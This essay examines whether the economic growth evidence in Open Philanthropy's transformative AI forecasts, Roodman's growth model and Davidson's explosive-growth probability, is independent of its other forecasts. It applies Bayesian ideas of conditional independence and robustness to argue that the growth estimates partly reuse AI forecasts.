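# Is long-run growth evidence independent of other forecasts of transformative AI?

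## What was Open Philanthropy's case, and what part did growth play in it?

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI powerful enough to bring a qualitatively different future, as large a change as the one that followed the invention of farming or the industrial revolution. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, wrote several reports on when it might arrive. One compared the computing power that AI needs with that of the human brain, another based its estimate on how many years people had already spent trying to build AI, and two more examined the growth of the world economy over thousands of years. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, combined these reports with a survey of AI researchers in a series of blog posts, and put the chance of TAI by 2100 at about two thirds.

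Several investigations that reach similar answers make a stronger case than one, provided that they are independent. If two forecasts share an assumption, one mistake can make both wrong, and if one forecast uses another as an input, some of their agreement comes from that input. Giving each forecast full weight then counts the same evidence twice. The growth research raises this concern more than the other investigations do, because one of Open Philanthropy's definitions of transformative AI is a rate of economic growth.

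### The organisation and its vocabulary

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) attributes the change mainly to the organization's growing work with donors other than Good Ventures. It has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to a press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It published the forecasts under its old name, and their purpose was practical, since the case for spending to reduce the risks of transformative AI is stronger the sooner it might come.

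The term "transformative AI" is older than the forecasts. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under one of his more concrete tests, an AI system would qualify if it could do the jobs that make up most of the world's full-time employment, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour. He meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. His reason was that a system with a few exceptional abilities might change the world without having all the others.

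Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, wrote a short note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, to clarify the definition. He explains that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, often imagining something smaller, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to a far more modest change. People continued to use the term loosely after his note. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* describes it as poorly defined, with some writers using it for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.

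Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on computing power and the brain, kept the comparison with the two revolutions when she described her work on the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). In the report, she quantified it by defining transformative AI as AI that drives gross world product to grow by about 20-30% a year.

Gross world product (GWP) is the world's total yearly economic output, or the number of people multiplied by their average income. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson (2021), another Open Philanthropy researcher, defines "explosive growth" as 30% a year or more, at which output would double every two to three years. A 30% rate is about ten times the average since 1900. At ten times its actual pace, the electrification of Britain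 and the United States, which lasted from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. The threshold is very high by the standards of current economic work on AI. In a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an "extreme" scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year, half of Davidson's threshold.

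Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20-30% a year. An economist who is confident that growth will stay near 3% until 2100 has therefore implicitly predicted that transformative AI will not arrive by then. Growth forecasts and AI forecasts cover overlapping events, so evidence against one can count directly against the other.

### Four lines of evidence

The simplest line of evidence is a survey of 352 AI researchers, published in 2017 by Katja Grace and colleagues. It asked about future progress, including when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, considers it the best survey available. But he notes that researchers who received a slightly different wording gave much later dates, which he takes as a sign that the respondents had not thought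 very hard about the question. He concludes that the survey agrees with his own probabilities but may not be very informative.

Cotra's method is called biological anchors. Developers build modern AI systems by training them, a process of trial and error that takes more computation for larger systems and harder tasks. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system on the scale of the human brain to do the hardest things people do, and then when someone could afford it. She also considered other benchmarks, including the amount of computation evolution performed in producing intelligent animals. Karnofsky summarizes the method for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He calls it the forecast he finds most informative, but warns that it needs many assumptions and has little history behind it.

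Davidson's method of semi-informative priors deliberately ignores almost everything known about AI. It resembles an old puzzle in which a person who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days must say how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Davidson replaces the sunrises with the years, researchers and computation that have gone into AI so far without producing AGI. A field that had failed for thousands of years would have poor prospects in the next few decades, but AI research dates only from about 1956 and its inputs are growing fast, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

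The fourth line is economic growth, and it rests on two reports. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman fitted a mathematical model to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years and ran it forward. His projection reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), the fullest treatment of the growth evidence, examines whether such a projection is believable. In Davidson's account, the historical record supports two conflicting stories. Growth has become much faster over ten thousand years, but output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for the past century and a half. He concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. In his blog summary, he put his central estimates at about 25% for explosive growth by 2100 and about 40% for stagnation. The first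 estimate already includes a forecast of AI, and he described both as unstable.

### The summary table

Karnofsky's 2021 post *AI Timelines* opens with a table comparing what he took from each of these approaches. From the survey, he took a chance of transformative AI of about 20% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about 70% by 2100. Biological anchors gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The central estimates from semi-informative priors were much lower, at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. His own overall estimate was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

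The growth row contains no probability. It lists Roodman's range of 2043 to 2065 and Davidson's statement that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century.

Some of the figures are less exact than they look. Cotra's headline numbers, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives them, were 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, where Karnofsky's table has more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. The rows also concern different events. The survey was about machines that outperform human workers at every task, the priors about AGI, and the growth reports about the world economy. Karnofsky acknowledges that presenting a single set of probabilities is a simplification, but argues that it is harmless because they all refer to something at least as capable as PASTA, his term for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed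 to speed up science and technology. If so, the figures should, if anything, understate the chance of PASTA. This argument is reasonable for the survey and the priors but fits the growth row less well, because an economy could speed up for reasons unconnected with AI, and AI could automate research without raising growth to 30%.

In 2016, Karnofsky had already written that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036, was at least 10%. The reports on biological anchors, semi-informative priors and growth did not yet exist. He relied on an earlier survey, long conversations with a handful of AI researchers he knew through GiveWell and the effective altruism community, and his reading of recent progress in machine learning. The 2021 table gives the same estimate for 2036, "more than 10%". The five years of research may have confirmed a sound judgement, or may have done little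 to move a view its sponsors already held, and the table alone doesn't show which.

### An answer to "that's too wild"

Karnofsky divided the table into two parts. The first, "Probability estimates for transformative AI," contains the survey and biological anchors. The second, "Angles on the burden of proof," contains semi-informative priors, economic growth, the history of exaggerated claims about AI, and the argument that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one in history.

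Karnofsky explains the division in an earlier post of the series. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he recalls that his own first reaction to a forecast of transformative AI this century was the same as many people's, that it is simply too wild. He tries to turn that feeling into an argument by comparing the forecast to someone's announcement that their start-up will be the next Google. Because almost no start-ups become anything like Google, the claim has a low starting probability whatever the business plan says, and the founder has to overcome it with specific evidence. Each row in the lower half of the table is an attempt to estimate how low the starting probability for transformative AI should be, and so how good a method such as Cotra's must be before anyone should take it seriously.

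The objection from growth is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, transformative AI would mean growth many times faster, and the world does not change at that speed. On this view, growth should already be picking up if AI were about to transform everything, but it has been sluggish in the richest economies. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable perspective and says it makes him sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI at 2036 or sooner. But he replies that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history, so the two steady centuries may turn out to be a pause. Roodman projects what would happen if the acceleration resumed.

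Karnofsky makes limited use of the growth evidence. He offers it as a perspective on the burden of proof and says it is not a "mainline forecast" of when PASTA will arrive. He also repeats Roodman's warnings that the model does not fully fit an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution, and that readers should take its projection loosely, as only making an upswing in the next century more plausible. On this reading, the growth evidence removes one reason for dismissing forecasts that give dates, but it does not help set the date. Someone who used it only in this way could hardly count it again as support for 2060.

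The entries in the lower half of the table overlap, however. In the row on the most important century, Karnofsky uses facts about growth to show that this century is unusual. He points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, and that the current growth rate cannot continue for more than about 80 more centuries. He also cites how recently AI research began, a point borrowed from semi-informative priors. Three of the four answers to "that's too wild" therefore rely partly on the same material. This matters little if each answer meets a different objection, but more if a reader takes them as four independent findings that the idea is reasonable.

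### "Broadly consistent"

Open Philanthropy's own researchers also presented the sources in a way that encourages readers to treat them as cumulative evidence. In an early section on why the organisation cares about explosive growth, Davidson's growth report gives Cotra's probabilities for transformative AI from biological anchors, about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson describes them as "broadly consistent" with expert surveys, citing the one by Grace and colleagues, and with plausible priors, citing his own earlier report. He then concludes that economics gives no strong reason to dismiss the estimates as too high. A reader who stops there has seen biological anchors, a survey, a calculation of priors and a study of economic growth, with no disagreement among them.

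The estimates are much further apart than the phrase suggests. Davidson's central estimate from priors was 20% by 2100, and the top of his reported range was 35%, compared with Cotra's 80%. In the blog summary, Davidson cites the 80% and the 20% almost side by side and calls both consistent with the predictions of AI practitioners, though he notes that the definitions differ slightly. The two forecasts are consistent only in the weak sense that neither makes the other absurd. There is a similar gap on explosive growth. Cotra defined transformative AI by growth of 20-30% a year and thought it 80% likely by 2100, while Davidson gave growth above 30% about a one-in-four chance. His slightly higher threshold and the years growth would need to build up after the AI arrived explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that they explain all of it.

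Davidson may have meant only the weak sense. He asked whether anything in economics ruled out Cotra's figures, and to answer that, it was enough that the other sources did not rule them out either. But it is easy to go from "consistent with" to "supported by", and Karnofsky sometimes does so in his wording. Just before he disclaims growth as a mainline forecast, he remarks that Roodman's dates of 2043 to 2065 are not too far from what his own probabilities suggest. Comparing the two timing forecasts has a point only if their agreement counts as some evidence. In the later summary, Karnofsky says that his overall conclusion rests on a number of technical reports that approach the question from different angles, and he does not exclude the growth reports.

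Two charges against the case follow from this. The first is that the lines of evidence share premises, data and people, so they would tend to agree whether or not they were right. Karnofsky concedes part of this charge. He discloses that many of the reports came from the organisation he helped to run, and he accepts the complaint that the group discussing these questions is small, homogeneous and insular. The second charge is that he and his colleagues gave the agreement too much weight. The first charge does not establish the second, because someone who knows that two forecasts overlap can allow for it when combining them. The final figures do not settle the matter by themselves either, since his two thirds for 2100 is lower than both the survey's 70% and Cotra's 80%. But Karnofsky also writes that, having examined the many angles, he believes more strongly than before that this could be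 the most important century. How much more strongly he should believe it depends partly on how much the angles overlap.

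## When do two lines of evidence count as independent?

Probability theory has an exact test for overlap between two pieces of evidence, and an example shows how much the overlap can matter. Suppose a town wants to know whether its new railway line will open on time. Only one in five such lines does, so the town starts with a probability of 20%. An engineer studies the project and predicts that the line will open on time. She has made that prediction for 80% of the lines that opened on time and 20% of those that opened late. Her prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 20%, or 4, which means it is four times as probable if the line will be on time as it is if the line will be late.

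Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply using odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 4, or 50%. An accountant with an equally good record then makes the same prediction. If his work is independent of hers, the town multiplies by 4 again and reaches odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If he copied her answer, his prediction adds no information and the probability stays at 50%.

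Of 1,000 such lines, 200 open on time and 800 open late. The engineer predicts a punctual opening for 160 of the punctual lines and 160 of the late ones. An independent accountant agrees with her about 128 of those punctual lines and 32 of those late ones, so 128 of the 160 lines that both approve, or 80%, are on time. An accountant who always copies her agrees about all 320, and only half of those are on time. One who copies half the time and otherwise judges independently would agree about 144 punctual lines and 96 late ones, so the town's probability of a punctual opening would be 60%. Copying half the time therefore removes two thirds of the 30 percentage points that his agreement could have added.

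Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed, one tells nothing about the other. The condition has two halves, one for the case where the hypothesis H is true and one for the case where it is false:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

Dividing the upper line by the lower gives the product of the two likelihood ratios. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use this to show that independent evidence accumulates, because if both ratios are above one, their product is larger than either. For cases where conditional independence fails, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions* gives a more general rule, which uses the probability of each new piece of evidence given all the earlier ones.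 The town then needs the accountant's likelihood ratio given the engineer's prediction. That ratio is 4 for the independent accountant, 1.5 for the one who copies half the time and 1 for the one who always copies. Multiplying the original ratios gives the right answer only under conditional independence, barring a numerical coincidence.

### Why agreement does not reveal dependence

Independent forecasters agree more often than chance would suggest because they respond to the same facts, so frequent agreement does not show that two forecasters are dependent. The accountant approves 32% of all lines but 50% of the lines that the engineer approves, even if the two have never met. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) gives a similar example with measuring devices. The first reading has a 26% probability of being positive. If it is positive,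 the probability that a second reading is also positive is 30% from a separate device and 51% from the same device. The probability rises in both cases, so someone who sees only two positive readings cannot tell whether they came from one device or two.

Shared mistakes are better evidence that two sources are connected than shared correct answers are. If a teacher finds the same strange wrong answer in two exam papers, that suggests copying, while the same correct answer shows little either way. This test requires knowing the right answers, and nobody yet knows whether transformative AI will arrive this century. We can therefore judge whether forecasts are independent only by examining how the forecasters reached their figures.

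Disagreement does not prove independence either. The engineer and the accountant might rely on the same faulty document but reach different dates because they use it differently. Davidson's semi-informative priors and Cotra's biological anchors could also share a premise, despite the wide gap between them.

### Five kinds of dependence

**Shared data.** The engineer and the accountant may both use one survey of the ground along the route. If the surveyors missed a bog, both forecasts will be too optimistic. Biologists made a similar mistake in the 1950s and 1960s, when they thought they had found a new structure, the mesosome, inside bacteria. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes, and with several techniques for preserving the cells. But as Stegenga and Menon recount, the evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples, and most scientists eventually concluded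 that the structure was an artefact.

A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purification method, which could have left traces of protein in the samples. The criticism was reasonable, but biologists now accept that the substance is DNA.

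**A shared premise.** The two forecasters may gather their own data but both assume that the government will keep paying for the line. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a case from research on group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Almost all of twelve mathematical models implied that group selection would rarely matter, although some of the biologists who built them were sympathetic to the idea. Michael Wade then found in experiments with flour beetles that it could be a strong force. When he went back to the models, he found that each made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which were unfavourable to group selection.

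Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent methods reach it, and "pseudorobust" if the methods only appear to be independent. If each of m methods has a probability p of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is p^m. For four methods with a 20% chance of error each, that is 0.16%. But if half of each method's risk comes from one premise that all four share, with a 10% chance of being false, the probability that all four are wrong is about 10%. Adding more methods that use the premise barely reduces it.

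A shared premise does little harm if it is almost certainly true. The engineer and the accountant, for example, also both assume that trains will still run on rails. Stegenga and Menon make the same point about wave optics, which is so well established that two instruments can both depend on it without weakening the case.

**One forecast used as an input to another.** The accountant may take the engineer's date for the end of tunnelling and add the time needed to fit out the stations. His forecast adds some value because he knows about stations, but both forecasts rely on the same tunnelling date. Any error in her date carries over into his forecast, but not the other way round.

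**Two forecasts can overlap because they use the same definition of the event.** Suppose the town decides that the line counts as open only when it carries 10,000 passengers a day. An economist's forecast of passenger numbers now bears directly on the opening date, even if she knows nothing about tunnels. If the engineer adopts the same definition, she has to forecast passenger numbers too. Both could also be right about when the line reaches 10,000 passengers a day but wrong about when residents can first catch a train, which is what the residents wanted to know. Cotra's definition of transformative AI brings economic growth into an AI forecast in the same way.

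Two forecasts may not be independent if the forecasters work in the same office, had the same teacher or read each other's drafts. They can share habits of thought that appear in no list of assumptions, and either might reconsider a figure that looks odd next to a colleague's. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four senses in which opinions can be independent. Which sense applies depends on the evidence people share and, more generally, on how they influence one another. Counting authors is only a rough check, because the group selection models had many authors with different sympathies and still shared the same errors.

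A small network can represent all five. It has a circle for the hypothesis at the top, with arrows to the circles for two forecasts below. The arrows represent differences in probability, so they do not imply that a future event causes a present forecast. The only path between the forecasts runs through the hypothesis, so fixing whether the hypothesis is true blocks that path and makes the forecasts conditionally independent.

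Shared data, a shared premise or shared people add another circle at the side, with arrows to both forecasts. The forecasts then stay connected through that circle even when the hypothesis is fixed. Using one forecast as an input to another adds an arrow from the first to the second. A shared definition adds a circle for the defined event, such as 10,000 passengers a day, between the hypothesis and both forecasts. Someone who already knew whether trains would be running on time could then still learn about one forecast from the other, because both also depend on the number of passengers.

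### Different methods and more varied evidence

Two methods are not independent just because they use different materials or theories, though philosophers have often treated them as if they were. Stegenga and Menon show this with a detective story. Half of the suspects in a murder come from the town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, 40% are blond and 40% have type A blood. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to a third.

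In a case that Stegenga and Menon admit is contrived, testing hair and testing blood have almost nothing in common as methods, yet the clues they produce are far from conditionally independent. The case shows why the difference between neuroscience and economic history is not enough to establish that biological anchors and growth projections are independent. Stegenga and Menon add that researchers can rarely verify conditional independence, because they would have to know how probable each combination of results is.

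*A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (Fitelson, 2001) counts two pieces of evidence as independent regarding a hypothesis if each supports it to the same degree whether or not we already have the other (as explained in Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, 2018). Conditional independence guarantees this. For example, the engineer's prediction multiplies the odds by 4 whether it comes before or after an independent accountant's.

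The definition needs a suitable measure of support. The gain in percentage points is unsuitable because it can differ for equally strong evidence. A third independent prediction with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the town's estimate by 14 percentage points, from 80% to 94%, while each of the other two, which were equally strong, raised it by 30. Fitelson argues that reasonable requirements rule out all but a very small class of measures.

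Bovens and Hartmann found cases where one source used twice supports a hypothesis more than two separate sources do, contrary to what most people would expect. In their model, a device is either perfectly reliable or gives random readings, and nobody knows which. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 50%, and some result is 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 10% likely if it is false. Each device has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive reading 20% of the time. Two positive readings from the same device raise the hypothesis's probability to 80%, but one positive reading from each of two devices raises it only to 77%. A random device would seldom give two positive readings in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the device works.

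This exception disappears if an unreliable device is as likely to give a positive reading as a negative one. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) also recovers the usual advantage of separate sources by assuming that unreliable ones are systematically biased, although it finds a further complication when independence comes in degrees. Even Claveau's model, according to *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), treats information from an unreliable source as totally irrelevant. Bias seems the more realistic fault in long-range forecasts because a false premise pushes the answer the same way each time someone uses it, so rerunning a forecast from the same premise provides no reassurance.

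Bovens and Hartmann's other exception is more relevant to a group that publishes several reports. If a device is probably unreliable, and unreliable devices usually give positive readings, a second positive reading from the same device on a different test can lower confidence in the hypothesis. For example, if a town suspects its adviser of approving every project, his next approval mainly confirms that suspicion. Open Philanthropy's reports do not fit this pattern well, because Davidson's were much more cautious than Cotra's.

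### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks that independence does not explain why varied evidence is valuable. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of one plant's pollen moving in water and suspected that their unusual size and shape caused the motion. He then tried other pollens, which also moved. Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, moved too, so the cause could not be a vital force in living matter. The experiments were nearly identical, and a fault in the apparatus could have spoiled all of them. Yet each was useful because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Jean Perrin later drew on experiments like these to argue that the motion came from unseen movements within the liquid.

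On Schupbach's account, a new line of evidence helps when we would expect the result if the favoured hypothesis were true and a different result if a surviving rival were true. The gain depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it explained the earlier results. Suppose that after the engineer's prediction the town gives 50% to a punctual opening, 40% to a delay caused by an undiscovered bog and 10% to other delays. A second engineer drills her own test holes and also predicts a punctual opening. If she would certainly have found a bog, and the other delays would not have affected her prediction, the probability of a punctual opening rises to 83%. If the town had instead given 5% to the bog and 45% to other delays, the same prediction would have raised the probability to only 53%.

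Stegenga and Menon accept much of Schupbach's criticism but still think that conditional independence describes one good form of independent evidence. The two ideas are compatible under the general rule, which uses the probability of the new evidence given the old. Under that rule, evidence that eliminates the right rival hypothesis can be worth more than independent evidence. Suppose that the accountant's 160 wrong approvals all concern late lines that the engineer had correctly rejected. A line they both approved could then not be late, even though each approval alone has a likelihood ratio of only 4.

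Philosophers disagree about how far this account applies to models. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that it applies to them only within limits, while Lehtinen holds that agreement among models can confirm a claim by strengthening its indirect links to observations. This matters for growth evidence, which consists partly of a historical record and partly of models that project that record forward.

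To apply Schupbach's test to growth, we need a specific rival explanation of why surveys and biological anchors would point to transformative AI this century even if it is not coming. We also need a reason to think the growth evidence would look different if that explanation were correct. One candidate is that recent progress in machine learning has made forecasters too optimistic. Roodman's projection counts against this explanation to some extent, because enthusiasm about AI did not produce the historical record of world output, although it may have influenced which questions researchers asked about that record.

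The historical growth record does less to rule out other rival explanations. Biological anchors might give early dates because Cotra underestimated the computation that transformative AI needs, and the record would be the same whether she did or not. Growth might also have stopped accelerating for good, and we would then expect the steady growth that the richest countries have had in modern times. Economic history does rule out the claim that growth has always been steady, and Karnofsky mostly uses it for that purpose.

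A growth estimate is not an independent check on an AI forecast if it already includes that forecast. Davidson's probability of explosive growth has this problem, so if enthusiasm inflated the forecasts of AI, it could have inflated his estimate as well.

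## Does the growth evidence already contain a forecast of AI?

Davidson's probability of explosive growth includes a forecast of AI, but Roodman's projection uses no information about AI. It relies on a link between output and population that broke down in the late nineteenth century. Davidson thinks only AI that can replace workers would make such a projection believable again.

### Roodman's curve

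The larger the world economy has become, the faster it has tended to grow. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, asks what would happen if that pattern continued. The technical version, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), expresses the pattern in an equation. Without its random shocks and a small term for depreciation, the equation is:

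growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world output, s reflects how much of that output society reinvests, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential, at a constant rate, but if B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy expands. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long as the last.

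Intervals that keep shrinking in this way add up to a finite total, so output in the equation becomes infinite on a particular date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half when Roodman wrote. Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, though it could still become enormous. He argues that such curves stop applying before they reach infinity because something they leave out becomes important, such as the time inventions take to spread or the limited supply of energy.

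Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and contain only 36 points, the first two of which are 5,000 years apart. The first point, $1.6 billion a year, is an estimated four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. For later dates he multiplied estimates of population by estimates of average income, most of them from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison's early figures cover only the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. That assumption produces a slight fall in average income during the century of the Black Death, although historians think incomes in Europe rose. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain.

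The random term represents events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. A shock changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth, so an early setback can delay everything that follows. Roodman ran the equation thousands of times from the same starting point to produce alternative histories. In one, the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not taken off by 5000 CE. The actual record mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations.

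Starting from 2019 output, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson used the same model to find the first year in which growth would exceed 30%, and reports a median of 2043 and an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky's table gives 2043 to 2065, which runs from Davidson's median to the end of his 80% range and so leaves out the earlier half of the projection.

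Someone who had never heard of AI could have made this calculation, and the model does not identify a cause for the future acceleration. Roodman brings in AI only when he interprets the result, where he calls AI "the most plausible channel" for another economic explosion. He also considers collapse. In one simulation he let economic activity use up natural resources, and output shot up and then fell to almost nothing. His projection becomes a forecast of AI only if a reader adds the premise that AI will cause the acceleration, which the historical data do not support.

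The 2047 date is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. Without the shocks and depreciation, the time left until infinite output is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. Reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year, and using that rate in the formula moves the date to about 2069. Roodman himself reports that growth since 1960 has been slower than his model predicts.

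When Roodman ended his preferred data series in 2000, the median predicted year for infinite output was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. The closeness of Roodman's dates to Karnofsky's own probabilities is therefore weak corroboration, since the same method would have given a noticeably earlier date two decades before.

### The link between output and population

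Davidson attributes the long acceleration to a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. He calls an input to production "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Before modern times, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable.

Technology makes the loop powerful because many people can use an idea at once. Doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output, because the new factories can use the same designs as the old ones. If knowledge doubles as well, output more than doubles. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. In the first generation every input doubles, and output rises to 2 × 2, or 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Output rises to 6 × 6, or 36,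 a ninefold increase after the first generation's fourfold increase.

The loop works only if population rises with output. That was plausible when food was scarce, but from about 1880 people in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose (the demographic transition). Extra output then made people richer and better educated but did not increase their number. Capital and technology could still accumulate, but in Davidson's account the returns to them alone were too weak to keep growth accelerating. When Roodman fitted his model to population instead of output, the median date for reaching infinity moved from 2047 to 2175, presumably because fertility had fallen.

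Davidson puts about 75% probability on semi-endogenous growth models being the explanation of steady modern growth. In these models new ideas become harder to find, so a constant rate of progress requires ever more researchers. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the same models can also explain the earlier period of accelerating growth, because they imply that growth accelerates only when higher output increases population. They also imply that growth will slow this century as population growth slows.

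Roodman is less sure that economists understand the steady period. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that steady income growth ultimately comes from population growth, but population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in output per person stayed close to 1.7%. Defenders of semi-endogenous models can reply that the number of researchers kept growing exponentially even as population growth slowed. Roodman finds it hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the longer pattern.

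AI could take over the role that population growth used to play. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. A company could then buy more labour by building more robots, so labour would again increase with output. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and more output. He argues that because this loop led to accelerating growth before 1880, we should expect it to do so again.

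He reaches a similar result from models that economists built to explain growth since 1900. These models usually assume that extra machines become less and less useful without extra people to operate them. If machines can replace the people too, that limit weakens or disappears, and many of the models predict explosive growth. In a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, though, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, so lasting acceleration requires either full automation or continual automation of new tasks.

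Someone who accepts Davidson's explanation has to give up Roodman's date as a separate estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Roodman's curve assumes that the old feedback loop has operated without interruption and will continue to do so. If Davidson is right, the loop has been broken since about 1880 and will restart only when AI can replace workers. We cannot infer from the historical record when that will happen. If it happens in 2090, explosive growth will not start before then, whatever the curve predicts for 2043. Someone who thinks growth could accelerate again without a new source of labour can still use Roodman's date, but has to explain why the demographic transition matters so little.

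### Davidson's probability

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, which he gets by multiplying two judgements. He gives a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to affect growth this century, and more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does.

The economics enters through the one third. Davidson considers many reasons why AI that could replace workers might still fail to raise growth to 30%. People may insist on human carers, for example, and a few essential tasks that nobody can automate could hold back the rest of the economy. Companies would still need to extract materials, carry out physical experiments and obey regulations. But he also notes that large economies have grown at 10% a year while catching up with richer ones, that people manage businesses growing at 30%, and that a single country without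 these obstacles might be enough. He puts the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, though he had spent very little time on that question.

The other judgement comes from forecasts of AI. Davidson says his growth report does not focus on the timing of AI. He cites the forecasts that Karnofsky's table lists separately to show that AI could arrive early enough. The table below gives their probabilities for 2080, and the last column shows the probability of explosive growth each would imply if AI had exactly a one-third chance of leading to it.

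| Source of the AI forecast | Chance of AI by 2080 | Implied chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, less favourable wording | about 30% | about 10% |
| Survey of AI researchers, more favourable wording | about 60% | about 20% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | about 70% | about 23% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | about 15% | about 5% |

The implied chance of explosive growth varies more than fourfold, although the economics is the same in every row. If someone relied on Cotra and then found a mistake that lowered her forecast from 70% to 15%, the growth estimate would fall from 23% to 5%. The growth estimate therefore cannot confirm the AI forecast it is based on.

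The 25% central estimate in Davidson's blog summary depends on AI in the same way. Suppose explosive growth is very unlikely without advanced AI, as his account of the demographic transition implies. A 25% chance of explosive growth then requires at least a 25% chance of AI. If AI has a one in two chance of causing explosive growth, the estimate requires a 50% chance of AI, and if it has a one in three chance, the estimate requires 75%. A reader who cites the 25% as a reason to expect AI is therefore citing Davidson's existing opinion about AI, reduced to allow for bottlenecks.

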